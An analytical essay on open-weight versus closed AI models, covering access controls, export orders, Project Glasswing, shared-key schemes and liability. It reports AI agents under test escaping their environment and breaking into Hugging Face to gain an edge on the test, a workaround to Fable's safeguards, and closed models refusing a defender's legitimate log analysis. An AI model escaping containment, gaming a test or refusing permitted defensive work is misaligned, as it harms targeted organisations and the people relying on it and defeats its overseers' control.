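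Open-weight models lag behind closed ones, so a defender who relies on an open-weight model may face an attacker with a better one.

Recent evidence supports the premise about single points of failure. On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its newest closed models. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, the order came in an unpublished letter and shut most of the world out of both models for about three weeks. A foreign hospital would have suddenly lost any service built on Fable 5, but could have kept running one built on a downloaded model.

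However, copies of a model share its flaws. National Law Review reports that Alibaba's Qwen family is the basis of about 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. If Qwen has a hidden flaw, many of the models built on it, often under other names, probably have it too. Open weights let users keep a model that its supplier withdraws, but don't protect them from a defect that all the copies share.

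The fourth premise comes from open-source software, where thousands of people can inspect a program and repair it. This works well for flaws that harm the user, who wants them repaired, but badly for misuse. If researchers find a way of phrasing questions that gets dangerous instructions out of a model, the developer of a closed model can block it for everyone. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version, but an attacker will keep the old one. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House committee on China, puts the cost of stripping the safeguards from an advanced Chinese model at a few thousand dollars of computing.

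A developer can instead try to keep a model from learning the dangerous skill. The Chinese company Moonshot said in October 2026 that it had removed data about hacking from the training data for its next open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a version trained without the filtering. Even with the filtering, the model did better than its predecessor. Nobody has independently checked the figures.

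### What Amodei supports

Amodei opposes banning open-weight models as a category and says Anthropic has never asked for such a ban. He calls models without dangerous capabilities a public good. His greatest fear is that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful AI and use it for military dominance or repression. That fear applies whether or not the government publishes the weights, and the most dangerous model might be one it trains in secret.

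He supports three measures. Two of them, chip controls and action against large-scale distillation, aim to slow Chinese developers. The third is mandatory pre-release testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The tests would check for the ability to assist cyberattacks and biological attacks, and for signs that the model would act against its users' intentions. Weaker models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt. Anthropic thinks tests should determine whether open weights add to the risk and whether developers can reduce it.

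The statement leaves open what should happen to a model that fails. A closed model that gives dangerous help might pass once its developer adds monitoring and filters. An open-weight model can't rely on either, so it would have to lack the dangerous skill or resist retraining. If the skill is hard to remove, strict tests would keep the most capable open-weight models from being released, even without a ban on the category. Alexander reports that the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and he thinks Amodei left readers to draw the obvious conclusion.

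Both sides have money at stake. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* points out that Nvidia sells chips and gains from every additional model that needs them, while Anthropic sells access to models that only it controls. Cheap open models could cut into Anthropic's profits just as it prepares to sell shares to the public. But OpenAI and Google also sell mostly closed models, and both signed the letter within days. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, says that Microsoft organised the letter and that it had 235 signatories by 2 August. A company's business therefore doesn't reliably predict its position, and is even less reliable for judging whether its arguments are sound.

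### The intrusion at Hugging Face

In July 2026 AI agents broke into Hugging Face's computers. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that the intruders reached some internal datasets and several credentials. Its security team had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events to find out what the agents had done.

The team first sent this material to leading commercial models. The models refused because the log was full of real attack commands and their safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* names Claude Opus and Fable among the closed models that blocked the work. The team then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that usually takes days.

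Hugging Face did not know at first whose agents had attacked it, but on 21 July OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. Sherman (2026) recounts in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that OpenAI had been testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. The models escaped from the test environment and attacked Hugging Face to get information that would help them pass the test.

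The case strongly supports the letter's signatories on one point. A defender needed a capable model during an emergency, the closed ones refused, and an open one worked. Running it in-house also meant that the stolen credentials recorded in the log never left the company. Sherman adds that if the United States had banned Chinese models, Hugging Face would have had only the tools that had just failed it. It might have found a less capable open-weight model from elsewhere, but it would have had to search for one during an attack.

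It gives less support to the idea that well-meaning holders of a technology contain those who misuse it. GLM-5.2 helped people understand the intrusion. Some press reports also credit it with detecting the attack, but the disclosure attributes detection to the company's existing AI-assisted monitoring and doesn't name the model behind it. Given the lag, GLM-5.2 was also weaker than the attackers' model, but the defenders didn't need a comparable model to read logs, just one that wouldn't refuse the task.

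A closed model might also have worked if Hugging Face had had access as a vetted defender, but the sensitive data would still have left the company's own systems. Hugging Face wrote that its experience "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other companies to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it.

Others drew larger conclusions from the case. In *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026), David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, says there is no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, says defenders need the same capabilities as attackers and that open models are the fastest way to supply them. Neither conclusion follows from the case, because it doesn't show what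 attackers would do with the same freedom.

The case also does not show that closed models are safe. The attackers were AI models that a leading developer of closed models was running on its own systems and failed to contain, so restrictions on open weights would not have prevented the attack. Someone who had needed no permission to use their model cleaned up afterwards. The case is therefore better evidence against relying on closed developers alone than it is for releasing every model.

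### Documented misuse of open-weight models

Attackers use downloadable AI models. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026) describes a Chinese-speaking attacker who used models from the Chinese company DeepSeek against organisations in Asia. A month later, Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) reported that hacking groups linked to the Chinese state had more than doubled their attacks since they began delegating routine work to AI and using it to write malware.

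These cases are weaker evidence against open weights than they look. DeepSeek also offers its models as an online service, so an attacker who uses one may not have downloaded it. State-backed groups could probably get a capable model even if no company published its weights. And a rise in attacks after hackers adopt AI doesn't show how much of the rise AI caused.

The most serious reported case is from South Korea. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, which cites public reports, an attacker breached several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions within days in late September and early October 2026. The attacker reportedly used a freely available Chinese tool that runs on a DeepSeek model and is meant to help defenders test computer security. The committee was arguing against Chinese models, so its account needs independent confirmation.

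Counting known cases would not show whether open or closed models are misused more. In September 2026, Anthropic revealed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. CBS News points out that Anthropic could find these users and ban their accounts because Claude runs on systems the company oversees. Suppose people misuse a closed model and an open one 100 times each. If the closed model's developer catches 30 of its cases and outside investigators find 5 of the open model's, the closed model appears six times as dangerous. A short list of known incidents involving open models is therefore poor evidence that they are safe.

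### Waiting for a small disaster

Alexander expects criminals to misuse open weights, but he thinks opponents should not fight for a ban now. In his view, the public resents even small sacrifices to prevent a disaster but will accept almost any measure after one. He therefore thinks campaigners should save their limited influence for dangers where it would be too late to act after the first disaster.

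He puts a takeover by superintelligent AI in that class, because such an AI would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning. Hacking is different because criminals with open models might do billions of dollars of damage, and governments would then ban the models long before the internet collapsed.

Biological attacks worry him more, but he applies the same reasoning to them. Most people who attempt one are incompetent, and the median incident on Wikipedia's list killed no one. He expects AI to make such attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times more effective. At that earlier stage, an attacker who would have killed one person with anthrax will kill two, and the government will panic and act.

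This depends on somebody attempting an attack while AI is only moderately helpful. Alexander says the strongest counterargument is that attempts are so rare, and AI improves so fast, that there may be none in that period. Going from twice as effective to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings. The table shows the chance that nobody makes an attempt in that time, if attempts occur at random at a steady average rate.

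| Average rate of attempts | Effectiveness doubles every four months (3 years in all) | Effectiveness doubles every month (9 months in all) |
|---|---|---|
| One every ten years | 74% | 93% |
| One a year | 5% | 47% |
| Three a year | 0.01% | 11% |

The lowest rate is plausible for attempts at mass killing, since Bleek knew of no new attempt with anthrax or another airborne agent in the ten years after the letters of 2001. Cruder attempts are more common, and Alexander expects AI to make attacks both more frequent and more deadly. If the rate rises from one every ten years to one a year, a warning becomes very likely when progress is slow, but still has only about an even chance when progress is fast. Alexander also answers that hacking alone will alarm people enough to lead to a ban.

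Even a timely warning might not be enough, because a ban on new releases can't recall models that people have already downloaded. Suppose a new open model comes out every four months, each doubles an attacker's effectiveness, and the first deaths come a year after the release of the model that made them possible. By then three better models are already on people's computers, and the next attacker could be eight times as effective as the first. Waiting is a reasonable policy for hacking, where societies can absorb the early losses and repair the damage. For biological weapons, waiting works only if small attacks follow new capabilities quickly and governments respond before the next few releases.

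The South Korean breaches look like the sort of early shock Alexander has in mind. They had not led to an American ban by early December, but they happened abroad, and a larger attack in the United States might have a different effect.

### What governments have decided

The American government has so far placed its toughest restrictions on closed models. Its 12 June order against Anthropic took effect at once because one company controlled access. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary framework for testing advanced models. National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* explains that the executive order must not be read as authorising compulsory licences for developing or distributing AI models.

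The practice may be stricter than the text. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a de facto licensing system and notes that, as of October, the administration had not published the framework. Outsiders could not tell which models it covered, so a developer planning to release weights could not be sure whether the government would object.

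Officials have mostly considered ways to discourage the use of Chinese open-weight models. A Department of Homeland Security order already keeps DeepSeek out of federal civilian agencies. In November the administration discussed making companies publicly disclose their use of Chinese models, according to Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Airbnb, for example, uses Qwen for customer service. According to the same article, officials had stopped short of restricting the Chinese developers themselves.

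The House committees' report of 20 November went further. Its proposals include banning Chinese models from federal systems and removing them from sensitive parts of critical infrastructure such as power grids, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. These rules would protect the government from hidden flaws in the models it uses, but not from attackers who download the same models. The report's two chairmen are Republicans, and their party lost control of the House in the November elections, so the proposals may not survive in this form.

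Congress has also considered a bill, which advanced in September, that would encourage the use of American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). On 2 December the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, asked lawmakers to preserve access to open weights (Dille, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026). If American open models replaced Chinese ones, businesses would depend less on China, but attackers would have at least as many models to choose from.

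In October, China proposed banning the export of AI technology that generates malicious software and restricting AI tools that search for security flaws. The draft was still open for comment, and it isn't clear how such a rule would apply to a general-purpose model that anyone in the world can download.

In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) argues that governments can still use export controls, but only at the right choke points. In November the United States tightened controls at one of these points by restricting remote access to its advanced chips.

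## Selective access and shared control

Most real arrangements for dangerous technologies mix centralised and distributed control. A controller can give the technology only to vetted users, which is selective access, as when a pharmacist sells morphine only to people with a prescription. It can require several people to act together before anyone can use the technology, which is shared control. It can also let almost anyone have the technology but charge them for the risk they create.

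### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not release its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave access to about 50 organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing. ITPro's *Anthropic is worried hackers could abuse its Claude Mythos AI model* names Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Cisco and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners. The other 40 or so organisations with access built or maintained critical software. The partners could use the model for defensive work. Anthropic offered up to $100 million of free use, after which they would pay.

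Hindustan Times' *Project Glasswing aims to secure the world’s software, and Anthropic’s mythology* was sceptical. It pointed out that in February 2019 OpenAI had called its GPT-2 model too dangerous to release, and that it had released the full model by November. It also noted that scarcity helps Anthropic charge a premium.

The programme has grown in stages.

| 2026 | Who gained access | What they got |
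|---|---|---|
| April | About 50 organisations | Mythos Preview |
| June | About 150 more, in over 15 countries | Mythos Preview |
| August | Business customers of a code-scanning product | Mythos 5's findings |
| October | Security professionals who pass Anthropic's checks | Mythos 5.1 |
| December | Vetted American public-sector teams | Mythos 5.2 on Amazon's government cloud |

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds*, the August customers see what the model finds but can't use the model directly, which makes it harder for them to turn it against anyone else. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced the October scheme, which has three tiers. A Korean summary, *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), explains that higher tiers block fewer requests but require stricter checks. Individual researchers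 can apply for the lowest tier, which covers defensive work, but only organisations can get permission to simulate attacks.

The partners soon found flaws much faster than before. By 22 May they had found more than 10,000 serious ones, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Some participants later reported finding at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) points out that these are the participants' own counts, and that Anthropic has not published how serious the flaws were or how many have been fixed.

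Repairs to open-source software have lagged far behind the discovery of flaws. Anthropic used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and reviewers checked 1,752 of the flaws it had rated as serious. About 91% were real, but only 62% were serious. By 22 May Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the software's maintainers, who had repaired 75 of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

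In November the security company VulnCheck reported that Anthropic's public register listed 37,966 findings and 217 repairs (*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, 2026). The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had assessed 25 of 34 reports and found that 19 described no vulnerability and six described minor ones.

Comparing the 217 repairs with all 37,966 findings makes the repair rate look worse than it is, because Anthropic had not yet told maintainers about most of the findings. Figures in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) imply that maintainers knew of about 5,100 valid flaws and had fixed 4% of them, which is still very low. But the register covers only open-source software and, as KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) notes, leaves out any repairs that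 companies such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products.

Selective access has probably helped most where the organisation that gets the model can also repair the code. Anthropic now holds details of thousands of unrepaired flaws in one place, which would be very useful to a thief.

### Who gets chosen

Anthropic decides who may use the model. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimated that, for most of the partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. By that standard, a thousand regional hospitals with 100,000 patients each could all be denied access, although together they serve 100 million people. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) argues that such restrictions concentrate power over AI in a few companies and government agencies and divert money and attention from better defences. It concedes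 that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of this kind.

Anthropic's best reply is that many partners supply software to others, so one repair can protect every hospital that uses a supplier's product. That holds if the hospitals install the update, but it doesn't help with systems they have built themselves. Anthropic also accepts that hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals will probably need such capabilities. It said in June that it could not yet release these capabilities to everyone because, as far as it knew, no developer had strong enough safeguards.

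The criteria for Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program have since become looser. Interact Software's *Interact joins Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program to strengthen enterprise intranet security* (2026) shows that by late October a company that makes office intranets could qualify. The public can use Fable, a version of the same model that passes risky requests to a weaker one. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in early tests the November version of Fable blocked about 55% fewer requests than the previous version. But a small hospital with no security staff may gain little from being allowed to apply to the program, and a defender under attack may have no time to apply, as Hugging Face's team found when closed models refused its requests in July.

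OpenAI launched a similar programme, Daybreak, in May. ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* says OpenAI built it on GPT-5.5 and a tool for securing code, and promised to combine greater defensive capability with verification and safeguards. Because GPT-5.5 was already public, OpenAI seems to have restricted what the model would do for each user, while Anthropic at first withheld its model from the public. Anthropic's October tiers brought the two approaches closer, because they also give verified users fewer blocks on models that anyone can use. The ITPro article also reports that Anthropic relaxed its confidentiality terms in May so that partners could warn outsiders about flaws they had found.

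Selective access mainly guards against people with no connection to a vetted organisation. With 200 organisations and 50 users at each, 10,000 people can use a model instead of millions, so misuse is much less likely. But an outsider could steal an employee's login. If each organisation has a 1% chance per year of losing control of its access, there is an 87% chance that at least one of the 200 will do so in a given year, and adding organisations raises that chance. The October rules require users in the lowest tier to adopt phishing-resistant logins by 15 December. Anthropic can also cut off a stolen login once it notices the misuse.

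Vetting users does nothing to guard against Anthropic itself, or against a government that can give Anthropic orders.

### The order of 12 June 2026

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department ordering it to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the letter gave no details of the national security concern behind the order.

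*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, sets out the legal grounds for the export controls. The department cited an unacceptable risk that the models would reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. It also relied on its power to put interim controls on emerging technologies.

The immediate cause of the export controls was a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon and five other companies had found it, and it gave access to the full hacking abilities of Mythos, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. Anthropic disputed its importance, saying the demonstration it had seen uncovered only a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without any workaround.

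The order allowed Americans to keep using both models. But Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both off for everyone. On 26 June the department let selected American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure use Mythos 5 again. It withdrew the order on 30 June. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them.

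Central control was fast here because one company ran both models and could switch them off within hours. Restoring access was slower. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the order was withdrawn after 18 days.

The order cut off almost everyone who used the models harmlessly, including defenders who lost Mythos 5 for two weeks, and it may have missed many of the dangerous users. If Anthropic was right about the workaround, an attacker could have got the same help from another company's model. And if Anthropic had been able to block only foreigners, an American criminal who knew the workaround could have kept using it. Officials could reply that they had to act before they knew how much the workaround revealed, and that going without two models for 18 days was a small loss if the workaround revealed a lot.

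The order's accountability is harder to defend. The department treated using a model over the internet as an export, although three of its earlier opinions had said that remote use of software did not count as an export. Congress was still considering a bill to give the department power over remote use. A customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Mayer Brown also reports that on 26 June another developer, at the government's request, released its new models first to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Officials could therefore influence who got a model without issuing an order.

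*Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes suspicions that the government was punishing Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Others thought the company had invited the order by advertising how dangerous Mythos was. Without seeing the evidence behind the letter, outsiders could not easily tell whether the order was a safety measure or a punishment. Anthropic says the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

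The order guarded against foreign attackers and spies, but not against American attackers or against officials who might use such a power for their own ends.

### When several people must agree

Anthropic and the Commerce Department could each cut off access without the other's consent. Under shared control, no single holder can act alone.

The best-known example of shared control is the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. In an American missile bunker, two officers have to turn their keys at the same time to launch, and the locks are too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally a second crew in another bunker has to do the same. The rule guards against an officer who goes mad or takes a bribe, but the president can still order a launch alone, because the officers check only whether the order is genuine.

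With cryptography, a group can require approval from any number of its members. A threshold signature is a digital approval that a group can produce only if at least *k* of its *n* key-holders take part. The idea builds on a secret-splitting method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979.

A secret can be split among three people so that any two of them can recover it. If the secret is the number 7, each person gets one point on a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7. On the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*, for example, the points could be (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two points determine the line, and therefore the 7. One point reveals nothing, because lines through it can cross the axis at any height. To require three people, the line is replaced with a curve that takes three points to determine. Real systems use a form of arithmetic based on remainders. With a threshold signature,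 each person uses their share to make part of the signature, and the parts combine into a whole one without anyone having to reassemble the secret.

Raising *k*, the number of key-holders who must approve use, makes misuse harder but legitimate use easier to block. Suppose each key-holder has an independent 5% chance of turning bad, and that a bad holder will approve misuse and refuse legitimate use. If three of five holders must approve, the chance that enough of them are bad to allow misuse is about 0.12%.

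| Keys needed | Chance that bad holders can misuse it | Chance that bad holders can block legitimate use |
|---|---|---|
| The only key | 5% | 5% |
| Any one of five | 23% | 0.00003% |
| Any three of five | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| All five | 0.00003% | 23% |

Letting any one of five keyholders act alone disperses control on a small scale. Requiring three of the five to agree makes both misuse and the blocking of legitimate use about 43 times less likely than with a single keyholder. Requiring all five nearly eliminates misuse, but gives every holder a veto. It is better than requiring three only if misuse would be more than about 190 times as bad as blocking a legitimate use. That may be true of launching a nuclear missile, but probably not of releasing a software fix.

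Holders may also be asleep or out of reach. If each is unavailable 10% of the time, the chance that legitimate use fails rises to 2.4% when three of five holders must approve and to 54% when all five must. A group that has to respond within minutes therefore can't require everyone's approval.

These figures depend on the holders being independent. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that something corrupts all five at once, such as a flaw in software they share or a government that can threaten them all. The chance of misuse is then at least 1% even if all five must agree. Holders in different countries, with different software, give better protection than five colleagues in one office.

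Shared control guards against a single corrupt insider, stolen key or abusive ruler, provided that the ruler can't command the other key holders. It fails if enough holders conspire to supply the required number of keys. It also works only if the technology won't run without the keys, so it can't stop someone who has downloaded an ordinary open-weight model from using it.

### Charging for risk

Other arrangements let almost anyone have a technology if they meet certain conditions. Officials must give a driving licence to anyone who passes a fixed test, so they have less opportunity to favour friends than a company that picks its own partners. Licensing keeps out people who are incompetent or have a dangerous record, but it does not stop a defector who has a clean record or never applies.

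Rules with fixed thresholds can also go out of date. *d/acc* cites SB-1047, a proposed Californian law that would have required safety tests for AI models costing more than $100 million to train. Soon afterwards, the Chinese company DeepSeek trained a model for a reported $6 million that was close to the best available.

Liability makes people pay for the harm they cause. Suppose a small company owns a hacking program worth $20,000 a year to it. Each year the program has a 1 in 1,000 chance of escaping and doing $50 million of damage, which averages $50,000 a year. Precautions costing $5,000 a year would cut the chance to 1 in 10,000 and the average damage to $5,000. The table shows what the company can expect to pay each year.

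| Rule | Without precautions | With precautions | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | $0 | $5,000 | Takes no precautions |
| Liability, and it can pay in full | $50,000 | $10,000 | Takes precautions |
| Liability, but it has only $1 million | $1,000 | $5,100 | Takes no precautions |
| Compulsory insurance | $50,000 | $10,000 | Takes precautions |

Liability fails in the third row because the company can't lose more than it owns. Compulsory insurance solves this by charging the company for the whole risk in advance, if the insurer can check whether the company takes the precautions. (The table leaves out the insurer's costs and profit.) If precautions were impossible, the company would give up the program, because the premium would be more than the program is worth.

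No insurer could cover a million deaths, and the United States faced a smaller version of this problem with nuclear power. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires operators to buy private insurance and, since a later amendment, to contribute to a shared fund after a serious accident. The law also caps what operators owe, so victims or taxpayers bear the risk of any losses above the cap.

Liability and insurance guard against carelessness, including by well-meaning people who underestimate a danger. They do little to stop someone who plans an attack and expects to escape or die. Nozick's worry that no payment can make up for some injuries also applies to both measures.

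### Buterin's proposals

Buterin prefers liability to most AI regulation because liability doesn't depend on predicting how the technology will develop. He would start with users, since they decide what an AI system does. Some users are poor or anonymous, so he would also accept making companies liable if they develop AI models or offer them as a service. He also suggests, more unusually, making people liable if an AI system takes over their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. They would be liable even if they had nothing to do with the attack, which would give laboratories and data centres a strong reason to secure their machines.

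This would pay for some of the dispersed defence he favours, though it could ruin a small business that a skilled attacker chose at random. He admits that liability would not restrain armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of a disaster with superintelligent AI.

If liability were not enough, Buterin would want a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two at a critical time. New industrial AI hardware would contain a chip that let it run only if three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, all signed an approval every week. Consumer computers would be exempt. The same signatures would work for every machine, so the bodies could not keep one country's machines running while stopping the rest. Buterin thinks this would make it much harder for governments to exempt their own armed forces.

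Any one of the three bodies could therefore stop the machines by refusing to sign. If each has an independent 5% chance of making the wrong decision, all three would wrongly approve only about one in 8,000 dangerous weeks. But at least one would wrongly refuse in 14% of safe weeks, switching off defenders' machines along with everyone else's. A body could also threaten to refuse unless it got something unrelated. Requiring two of three signatures would reduce wrongful stops to 0.7% of safe weeks, but raise wrongful approvals to 0.7% of dangerous weeks.

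The pause guards against a company or government that refuses to slow down, and against an AI system that needs large data centres. It doesn't affect older machines without the chip, or a country that makes its own hardware and rejects the scheme. Buterin calls both proposals temporary, because he expects that anything a supercomputer can do will be possible on a laptop about five years later.
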